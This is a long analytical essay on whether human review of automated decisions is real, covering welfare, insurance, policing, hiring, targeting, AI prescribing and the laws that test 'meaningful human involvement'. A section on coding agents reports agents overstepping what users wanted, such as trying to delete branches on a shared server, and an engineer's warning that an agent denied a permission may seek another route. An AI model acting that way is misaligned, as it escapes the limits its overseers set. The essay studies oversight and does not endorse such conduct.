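The government demanded money in this way from more than 400,000 people. In 2019 it conceded in court that such an average couldn't prove a debt. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

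Robodebt is good evidence for having a person check the facts behind a decision as well as the calculation. The arithmetic behind the student's debt was right, so an officer who checked only that would have approved it. An officer who asked for her payslips would have seen at once that she owed nothing. The Dutch reviewers had a file to read, but they worked under a harsh rule and with a suspicion that nobody had explained to them. The two cases aren't a controlled comparison, since the countries had different benefits and laws, but they suggest that a government can't undo the harm of a bad rule by having someone check that the software has applied it.

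People caught Robodebt's errors on appeal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled several times that averaging income was not enough to establish a debt. The department didn't challenge the rulings in court and kept the scheme running for two more years, so Carney's decisions helped hardly anyone other than the claimants in those cases.

### The answers side by side

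| System | What the person decides | What they see | Time | Freedom to disagree | How often they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PxDx | Whether to sign a denial | Codes, coverage policy and basic claim details, according to Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average in leaked records, which Cigna disputes | Allowed, but slower, and Cigna tracked cases cleared | Unknown |
| nH Predict | In dispute | A projected length of stay, among other things | Unknown | A reported goal of staying within 1 percent of the projection | Unknown |
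| Recruitment tools | Who goes through to the next stage | A score and the candidate's answers | A glance for low scorers in the ICO's example | Allowed, at the cost of reading more applications | Not measured |
| VioGén | How to answer the form, and whether to raise the risk level | The woman's account, other evidence and the software's rating | Up to 72 hours for the final version | Upwards only, and a higher level obliges the police to do more | About 5 percent of cases in a 2014 study |
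| Dutch childcare benefits | Whether a flagged application was in order | The file, without the reasons for the score | Unclear | Limited by a strict rule on repayment | Unknown |
| Robodebt | Nothing, in many cases, before the debt notice went out | Not applicable | Not applicable | The claimant had to disprove the debt | Not applicable |

The last column has the most gaps, though it should be the easiest to fill, because any of these organisations could count how often its reviewers changed an output. An organisation has little basis for telling the public that its staff make the final decision if it can't say how often they depart from the software's output.

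### Where reviews fall short

In most of these systems, someone had made the decisive choice before a reviewer saw the case. Cigna had chosen which diagnoses justified a nerve test, and Dutch officials had decided to require full repayment. Deciding in advance can be reasonable, because a rule that everyone can read beforehand may be fairer than thousands of separate judgements. It is a fault when the organisation answers complaints about the rule by pointing to the reviewer, who can't change it.

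Reviewers also tend to see little beyond the score or the data behind it. This was true of Cigna's doctors and the Dutch civil servants. The hiring managers, however, had every candidate's answers on the screen and ignored most of them. Giving reviewers more information therefore won't help much unless they also have a reason to read it.

That reason is often missing because disagreeing has more drawbacks than agreeing. A medical director can finish with a claim by signing, but not signing means opening the file and getting a worse scorecard. For a Spanish officer, the drawback may be the demand on other people's time, since a higher risk level commits the police to more protection. If the officer can't arrange the measures, the ministry's rules require her to report this to someone who can assign the staff.

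The risk of blame can also push reviewers to disagree with a tool. In the American federal probation system, officers may override the risk level that a scoring tool assigns to someone under supervision. A study co-written by Anthony Flores found that nearly all of these overrides raised the level, although the officers can also lower it, unlike the police in Spain. They may have noticed more dangers than reassuring signs. But an officer who lowers someone's level will look careless if that person commits a crime, while one who raises it needlessly will seldom hear about it. Before an organisation takes a high override rate as proof of independent judgement, it should check whether the overrides all go the same way.

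Finally, reviewers rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. Most patients don't appeal, rejected applicants get jobs elsewhere, and successful police protection doesn't show up in the data. This lack of feedback may be the hardest of the four shortfalls to notice from inside an organisation, because a reviewer who never hears about her mistakes will feel that she is doing well. It also hides the other three shortfalls. If Cigna had regularly asked independent doctors to review a random sample of its denials, it would have known how many patients were in van Terheyden's position.

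### A system that comes closer

Breast cancer screening in Sweden avoids most of these problems. Many Swedish regions now use AI to support radiologists, as in the MASAI trial. The radiologist sees the mammogram as well as the risk score, so she can look for a tumour instead of guessing why the software gave a high score. She can also disagree with the software, as the trial's radiologists often did when it put a woman in the highest-risk band. Follow-up tests show whether the women recalled had cancer, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that radiologists missed.

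The software still decides in advance whether one or two radiologists will read the image. That choice is important, but the researchers tested it on more than 100,000 women. Screening also has advantages that managers elsewhere can't copy. Doctors can usually establish whether a woman has cancer, and radiologists have no financial interest in missing it. By contrast, an insurer saves money on each denial, and no comparable test can establish whether a claimant reported her earnings "within a reasonable time".

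Among welfare systems, Britain's checks on benefit advances have some of the same strengths, since staff review the claimant's information without seeing the risk score. But the department judges the model by the staff's refusals, so if a refusal is wrong and the claimant doesn't challenge it, both the model and the employee appear to have been right.

### How typical the scandals are

PxDx, nH Predict and the two welfare schemes are well known because something went wrong, or because someone alleges that it did. Reporters are unlikely to investigate an insurer whose doctors read the files, and nobody sues over a refusal that a caseworker prevented. These cases can therefore show how human review fails, and Robodebt shows how much harm can follow when there is none, but they can't show how often review fails.

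The ICO's findings are better evidence of ordinary practice, because they concern common software and employers who mostly believed they were providing human review. But they are not a representative sample, and the ICO does not say how many employers fell short. It does cite a survey of 1,000 recruitment and human resources workers in Britain, in which 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely. A background-checking company ran the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the practice evidently extends beyond a few bad employers.

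Lobna Hemid's case alone would make VioGén look like a disaster, and the overall figures on repeat attacks alone would make it look like a success. Neither shows whether the officers improve on the software's ratings. Spain could find out by publishing how often officers raise a rating and what happens afterwards to those women and to the others. The figure that people still quote comes from a study published in 2014, although the system has now produced more than seven million assessments.

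## How speed and volume limit review

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 cases a day and wants a caseworker to spend six minutes on each, which is enough to read a file and perhaps make one short phone call. The work takes 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, so the agency needs 125 people who each review cases for eight hours without a break. If it keeps the same 125 people while the number of cases grows, the time for each case shrinks:

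| Cases a day | Time for each case |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 minutes |
| 20,000 | 3 minutes |
| 50,000 | 72 seconds |
| 100,000 | 36 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 seconds |

Even the last figure is three times the 1.2 seconds that leaked records gave for Cigna's doctors.

When a few cases need much longer than the rest, most cases get less than the average review time. If one case in 20 needs an hour of enquiries, those 500 cases take up half of the agency's 1,000 hours, and the other 9,500 get about three minutes each instead of the average six.

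The agency could instead require caseworkers to spend six minutes on each case. If 12,000 cases arrive each day, 2,000 go unreviewed. After 20 working days, 40,000 claimants are still waiting for an answer or, if the software can decide without a caseworker's approval, have received one that no one reviewed.

More staff would solve the problem of volume, but they can't help when the decision window is too short for any human. A bank may have two seconds to accept or block a card payment while the customer stands at the till. If a review takes one person six minutes, 180 people can't finish it in two seconds. The bank has to decide in advance what its software may block, or find a way to delay the decision.

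When an organisation says human review is impossible, it may only mean that review is expensive. If ten times as many reviewers would have enough time, the obstacle is cost. The deadline may also be the organisation's own choice, like the fourteen days after which the software at Nina's agency could refuse a claim.

### Approving an agent's next step

An AI agent completes a task in many small steps, so one user can face hundreds of decisions a day. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked the user to approve or reject a proposed action before it ran a command or changed a file.

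Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. To catch this, she would have to notice one detail in a line of code, probably while thinking about something else.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for a whole task. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

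In one experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers.

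Anthropic ran the study to test "auto mode", in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. This check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

The automated check did somewhat worse in an earlier test, letting through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. But it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August because few users seem to be that careful.

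As people gain experience with an AI agent, many stop approving each step and rely on interrupting the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

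Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible for some of them, since the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. But another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers said they rarely monitored an agent while it worked. Instead, they set limits beforehand, agreed a plan with it, broke the task into small pieces and reviewed the result.

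Developers took shortcuts even in the final review. Some assumed that the agent had followed a good plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Others skimmed the agent's summary. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Corrections add to the reviewer's work. If an agent writes 2,000 lines and revises them three times, a developer who rereads everything after each revision reads 8,000 lines in total. One participant approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked, but others let agents run freely on prototypes.

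Putting most of the review effort into the plan makes sense because one decision there can prevent dozens of bad steps. This is consistent with Claude Code's users rejecting 39 percent of plans. But a plan can also influence its reader's judgment, as Anthropic's trial with analysts showed. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people in the summer of 2025 about fairly small tasks. Agents now run for much longer, so it is harder to watch them and to read everything they produce.

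Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told the technology site The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's June 2026 article *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* is based on that interview, though it appeared to report a finding by Amazon.

Brandwine was applying an idea from his 2017 talk on the "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. He compared it to the way a nurse responds to every alarm on her first day but not after weeks of false ones. The article cites no measurements from Amazon, so the statement is best read as an experienced engineer's judgement. Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, supports that judgement.

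Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after a series of incidents linked to AI-assisted code changes, although Amazon said only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools. Reviewing a finished change is more manageable than approving every command that went into it.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war they could adopt these lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he typically spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024).

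According to Fortune (2024), the anonymous officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, that its list at one point included as many as 37,000 people, and that the military knew it was only 90 percent accurate. Fortune could not verify their accounts.

If 90 percent accuracy meant that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that a target was male would not reveal that the software had wrongly identified a man as a militant.

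The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, they describe Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and say that nobody may be identified as a target solely for appearing in it (IDF, 2024). According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to strike, after individually assessing the expected military advantage and harm to civilians. The IDF call reports that the software selects targets autonomously "completely false".

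The IDF's statement describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be partly right. But they conflict on whether, early in the war, officers had to examine the intelligence behind a name. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Records of how long officers spent on each target and what material they opened could settle much of the dispute.

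The Conversation cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence office called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". That claim is doubtful if it refers to staffing. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 100 people, a number an army can supply, about 46 eight-hour days.

The time to strike may be short because a target moves, but an analyst can check whether someone belongs to an armed group before his location is known. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that reviews as hurried as those reported probably resulted from automation bias, tired analysts and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. More staff would reduce the fatigue, but the pressure would remain if commanders then asked for more targets.

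### Limits, delays and samples

An organisation that can't review every case properly can decide in advance what its software may do. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the user's project without any check, because the user can undo the edits. Other actions, such as running commands, go through an automated check. By default, that check should never approve sending private code or passwords to an outside service. Amazon bars its agents from certain destructive actions and limits what each agent can access.

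Such limits work even when there is too little time for a human to decide, because people have made the choice in advance. If software enforces them, they also don't depend on anyone's attention, unlike a written rule that tells tired analysts to check carefully. But someone has to foresee the danger. Brandwine warned that an agent without permission to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result, and said that explaining the reason for a limit worked much better. In a welfare agency, a fixed limit can also block an exception that a claimant deserves.

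Delaying an action for human review makes sense when nobody can undo it. In the sample of about a million agent actions that Anthropic studied, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take 80 irreversible ones, and one person could review them all in an eight-hour day, spending six minutes on each. However, an AI model classified each action in isolation. Reversibility also depends on who is affected. Nina's agency can restore a payment a week after stopping it, but by then she may have missed her rent.

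Delaying a decision helps only if someone uses the time to review it. If an agency holds every refusal for three days and then sends it unread, the delay only gives complaints time to arrive.

Random sampling lets reviewers examine fewer cases more thoroughly. The agency with 10,000 cases a day could spend an hour on each of 200 cases, which would take 25 people instead of 125. If 2 percent of the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about four errors. The precision of the estimated error rate depends almost entirely on sample size, so a sample of 200 would give about as precise an estimate if the agency handled a million cases a day.

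That makes sampling the best way to keep checking a system as it grows, but it does little for any particular claimant. About 196 of the day's 200 errors fall outside the sample. The people affected can get those errors corrected only if the agency finds a pattern and goes back to fix similar cases, or if they can still ask for a review.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

An organisation can also start with full review and reduce it in stages. Claude Code's users do this informally when they let the agent run more freely, usually because they have come to trust it and without measuring how many mistakes they or the agent make. Utah is trying a more formal version.

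In October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients enter their medical details and upload photographs of their face. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and a clinician takes over if a patient needs something else or doesn't improve, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

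1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, physicians review the prescriptions after the AI has issued them.
3. Physicians then check a weekly sample.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover about 500 patients, bringing the total to 600. From the 101st patient onwards, a patient may have started using the wrong cream before a physician sees the prescription.

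The first 100 prescriptions can reveal a bad system but not a fairly safe one. If the AI makes a serious error in 1 percent of prescriptions, the chance that any one is sound is 0.99, and the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37 percent. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 | Chance of none in 500 |
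|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 3% | 4.8% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the state can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 3 percent. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent, which would still allow up to 60 serious errors in the next 10,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how often doctors make similar ones.

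These figures hold only if the physician notices every error. If she catches only half of them, finding no errors in the first 100 recommendations rules out only error rates above about 6 percent. She might well miss some, because she sees the AI's recommendation and, after dozens of sound ones, has little reason to expect a mistake.

Reviewing only the first 100 patients can also miss rare cases. If one patient in 500 takes a medicine that makes the usual cream unsafe, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the first 100 does, so the physicians would probably never see how the AI handles such a case.

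Fadul pointed out that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A test that large can reveal much rarer errors, if it includes the right cases and someone reliably established the correct answer for each. The first 100 patients are more useful for finding problems that appear only in real use, such as poor photographs or incomplete medical histories.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In its first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At that rate, they would dispute nine of the first 100. But according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements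 generally involved mild risks. All nine disputed recommendations could therefore be errors, or none. Having two physicians judge each case independently would help separate the AI's mistakes from ordinary differences of opinion.

Doctronic also faces a longer period of full review. The law firm Dinsmore's summary, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, says physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting each class separately is sensible because 250 sound renewals in one class are little evidence about another.

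Nolla's weekly sample has to detect changes as well as rare errors. Suppose physicians check 20 of 1,000 prescriptions a week, and a software update raises the error rate from 1 to 5 percent. The AI would then make about 50 errors a week, but there is a 36 percent chance that the week's sample would contain none. One error in the sample would be weak evidence of a change, since that would happen in about one week in six even without the update. Returning to full review after each major update would catch the problem sooner. The weekly follow-ups with patients may also help, though they are more likely to reveal a cream that irritates the skin than a missed diagnosis.

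Patients outside the sample need other protection. In Doctronic's pilot, the AI must pass complex cases and conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, so a patient can still hold Nolla responsible for a harmful prescription that no physician checked.

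## Whether the law can tell real review from a signature

If the software at Nina's agency proposes 10,000 refusals a month, reviewing them at six minutes each would again take 1,000 hours, while signing them at ten seconds each would take about 28. If a law restricts only the decisions that software makes alone, and courts accept any signature as a human decision, the agency can avoid the restriction with about 28 hours of staff time. Reviewing the refusals properly would protect claimants but give the agency no further legal advantage.

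Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, creates this incentive. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but safeguards then apply, such as a right to contest the result. Article 22 does not apply to a decision in which a human takes a real part.

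European regulators' guidelines say that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", as the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes. It is hard to prove whether a review met this standard, because a careful review and a ten-second one can leave the same record: a name, a date and the word "refused".

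### When the score is already the decision

The law can avoid this problem by looking at the effect of the score instead of the reviewer's conduct. A bank in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while the banks made the decisions. If that were right, Article 22 might have applied to neither company, since the bank could say its employee had made the decision and SCHUFA could say the bank had.

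In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judgment makes statistics about outcomes relevant, but it doesn't define "strongly". A high refusal rate among people with poor scores isn't conclusive, because a careful employee might have refused most of them anyway. Comparing applicants just above and just below a threshold gives better evidence. Suppose a bank refuses 90 percent of people who score 49 and 15 percent of people who score 50, although their finances are almost identical. The score must then be deciding most of those cases, even if an employee signs the letters.

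### Uber's reviewers

Drivers in Britain and Portugal went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that specialists in its risk team had investigated the software's warnings and made the decisions. A court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained how well qualified the staff were, and the staff had not heard the drivers' side.

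Uber had the records and the employees, so the lack of evidence counted against it, and the appeal court didn't have to find that the staff had failed to think. This fits the GDPR's general rule that an organisation must be able to show that it complies. Otherwise, a driver would have to prove what happened in an office he has never seen.

The Dutch regulator has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). Software temporarily blocked accounts when it detected suspected fraud and permanently blocked some drivers with low ratings. The regulator also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a block.

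A fine that large changes an organisation's incentive only if it expects to be caught. At £20 an hour, Nina's agency would save about £19,000 a month by choosing the ten-second review. The Uber investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, who knew they had lost their accounts. A claimant whose refusal has a caseworker's name on it has less reason to suspect that software made the decision.

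### What European rules expect of a reviewer

In March 2025 the Dutch regulator published draft guidance for consultation to help organisations work out whether their own review is meaningful. Its questions include whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can correct its data and how they can overrule it. If reviewers aren't free to decide that other factors are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

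Its examples are useful because the missing facts are ordinary. An algorithm might treat an amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late when he had been at the dentist.

The guidance also covers pressures that a job description wouldn't reveal. In one example, a company that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. The reviewers may have the file, the training and formal permission to disagree, but they know what the company wants. The regulator says its questions are not a checklist, which is sensible but makes them harder to enforce.

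Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system where appropriate. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

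These duties apply even if a person makes the final decision, so a company can't avoid them by hiring someone to sign. The Act lets companies argue that some systems aren't high-risk because they only do preparatory work, but it doesn't allow this argument for systems that profile people, which would include one that produces a score like Nina's.

The oversight duties were due in August 2026. McClune (2026) says in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies now have until December 2027, and complains that nobody has said exactly how to comply. Even then, Article 14 will mainly show whether an overseer could have stopped a bad decision, and an overseer can have a clearly labelled override button without ever pressing it.

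### Britain's new wording and an old duty

In February 2026 Britain replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22D lets ministers specify cases that do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

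The new law also gives organisations less reason to pretend that a human reviewed a decision, because it allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. This is why the ICO could let recruiters keep automated rejections as long as they provided those safeguards.

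Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026. Crick quotes its conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough. The committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

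Independence of this kind is hard to prove. About half of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and could sincerely have told a court that they had exercised independent judgement.

British public bodies have an older duty, and it is easier to check whether they have met it. In *Tameside*, a case reported in 1977, the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had tried to force a council to reorganise its schools. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

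There is a good argument that this duty applies to officials who follow AI advice. A score of 0.83 indicates how often similar claims are fraudulent, but Nina's caseworker has to decide whether Nina declared her earnings correctly. If one phone call could answer that and the caseworker doesn't make it, she arguably hasn't taken reasonable steps, even though she signed the refusal herself. A judge can check the file to see whether she made the call, and doesn't need to know what she was thinking.

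The duty is limited. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said judges should intervene only if no reasonable public body could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. An agency with thousands of claims could argue that a phone call for each would be unreasonable. The duty also doesn't bind private insurers or employers.

British judges have nevertheless refused to accept human review as an excuse for not investigating a tool. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, in which officers checked each match before acting on it. The court ruled that the force had still breached its equality duty because it had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

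### California and Colorado start from opposite ends

California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's new AI law both take effect on 1 January 2027. They differ greatly in how they treat an ordinary arrangement in which software scores people and a person decides.

California's rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for "human involvement" in a decision. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The rules do not cover a company that meets all three conditions, so companies have a strong reason to claim that they meet them.

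The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whether to hire someone or grant a loan. The software's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A system that meets this test is covered even if a human makes the decision.

After a bad outcome, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a fraud flag like Nina's might not be covered.

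Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it materially influenced the decision. In an earlier draft, the output also had to be consistent with the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not include that condition.

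An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output. It can also show that the decision-maker had enough time, authority and expertise, or that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of her review, but not if a manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

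Colorado had considered a stricter test. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes an option in the August draft under which a company could rely on a judgement that its decision-maker had recorded before seeing the output. The department chose the other option, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, had expected to be easier for companies to satisfy. That choice gave up unusually good evidence of whether the output influenced the decision, such as a record that a manager wrote "interview" and changed it to "reject" after seeing a low score.

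When someone asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish within 45, and AI "may not assist". Staney notes that the rules aren't yet final and that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That lawsuit began in April 2026 as a challenge to the law's predecessor (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

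### Too broad or too easy to escape

Business groups think Colorado's law covers too much. CCIA, a technology industry association, complained in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that the law's threshold was far lower than California's. It wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human keeps full authority over the decision. That would restore the old incentive, because an employer can easily grant authority on paper.

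The US Chamber of Commerce made a better objection to the October draft, which still required the output to match the outcome. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that this requirement confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy. Suppose a manager and a tool each judge 90 percent of candidates correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82 percent of candidates even if the manager never looks at the tool's output. Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the tool influenced her.

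However, the employer can rebut the presumption by showing what the manager read, whereas a rejected candidate has no access to that evidence. The adopted wording also seems to meet part of the objection, since a manager's agreement with the output no longer triggers the presumption. But decisions against the output now help the employer's case, and a company with a good tool and a good manager will have fewer of them to show.

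EPIC, an American privacy group, raised the opposite objection. At the October hearing its counsel, Kara Williams, said that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility. This objection has some force because a company decides for itself whether it could rebut the presumption. If it thinks it could, it may conclude that it owes the candidate no notice or review. The candidate may then never learn that there was a score, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

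The notices could be useful when people do get them. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required companies to describe the roles of both the software and any human reviewer. In one of its examples, an employer tells a candidate that the software's score counted as much as her interviewers' scores. She could check that claim by asking the interviewers, but she couldn't check a statement like "a human made the final decision" that way.

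### Position and effect

Most of these tests concern the reviewer's position, meaning the authority, training, time and information she has. Fewer concern the effect of her work:

| Test | The reviewer's position | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in the Uber appeal | Qualifications | Whether staff heard the drivers |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and the means to override | Nothing specific |
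| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Left open | How far profiling produced the decision |
| California | Knows how to use the output and can change the decision | Analyses the output and other relevant information |
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Time, authority and expertise | Reviews other information, or departs from the output |

Before anyone comes to harm, an inspector can check whether a reviewer has the training, authority and time to do the job. If a caseworker must sign 200 refusals in an hour, her workload alone shows that she can't review them. But reviewers who have all three can still review badly. The physicians in Pakistan who did worse after receiving wrong advice had training, full authority over their diagnoses and more than 12 minutes for each case.

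Hennis suggests that a reviewer should reach a different outcome from the software often enough "to prove the route is real". Frequent overrides show that staff can depart from the software's output, but not that they do so in the right cases.

### What an override rate can prove

The override rate, like the value of a review, depends on the system's error rate (e), the share of errors corrected (c) and the share of correct outputs wrongly overturned (f).

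override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The rate alone doesn't reveal any of the three. Four invented agencies, each with 10,000 cases, show how misleading it can be:

| Agency | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Overrides that corrected an error | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| B | 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,920 |
| C | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 |
| D | 100 | 2,000 | 90 | 1,920 |

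Agencies A and B both override 1 percent of outputs. A's reviewers are excellent, while B's leave almost all errors in place. Agencies C and D both override 20 percent. C's reviewers remove most of a bad system's errors, while D's ruin a good system's outputs. An investigator who saw only the override rates might accuse A of rubber-stamping and praise D for its independence.

Knowing the system's error rate helps a great deal. If overriding a wrong output always corrects it, the final error rate is at least the difference between the system's error rate and the override rate. At B, the software is wrong in 20 percent of cases and reviewers change only 1 percent, so at least 19 percent remain wrong. At D, only 1 percent of outputs are wrong but reviewers change 20 percent, so at least 19 percent end up wrong.

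A match between the two rates is less informative. If software is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers override 5 percent, they may have caught every error, or they may have missed every error and overturned only correct outputs, leaving 10 percent of cases wrong. Even an override rate of zero shows only that the reviewers corrected nothing, possibly because there was nothing to correct.

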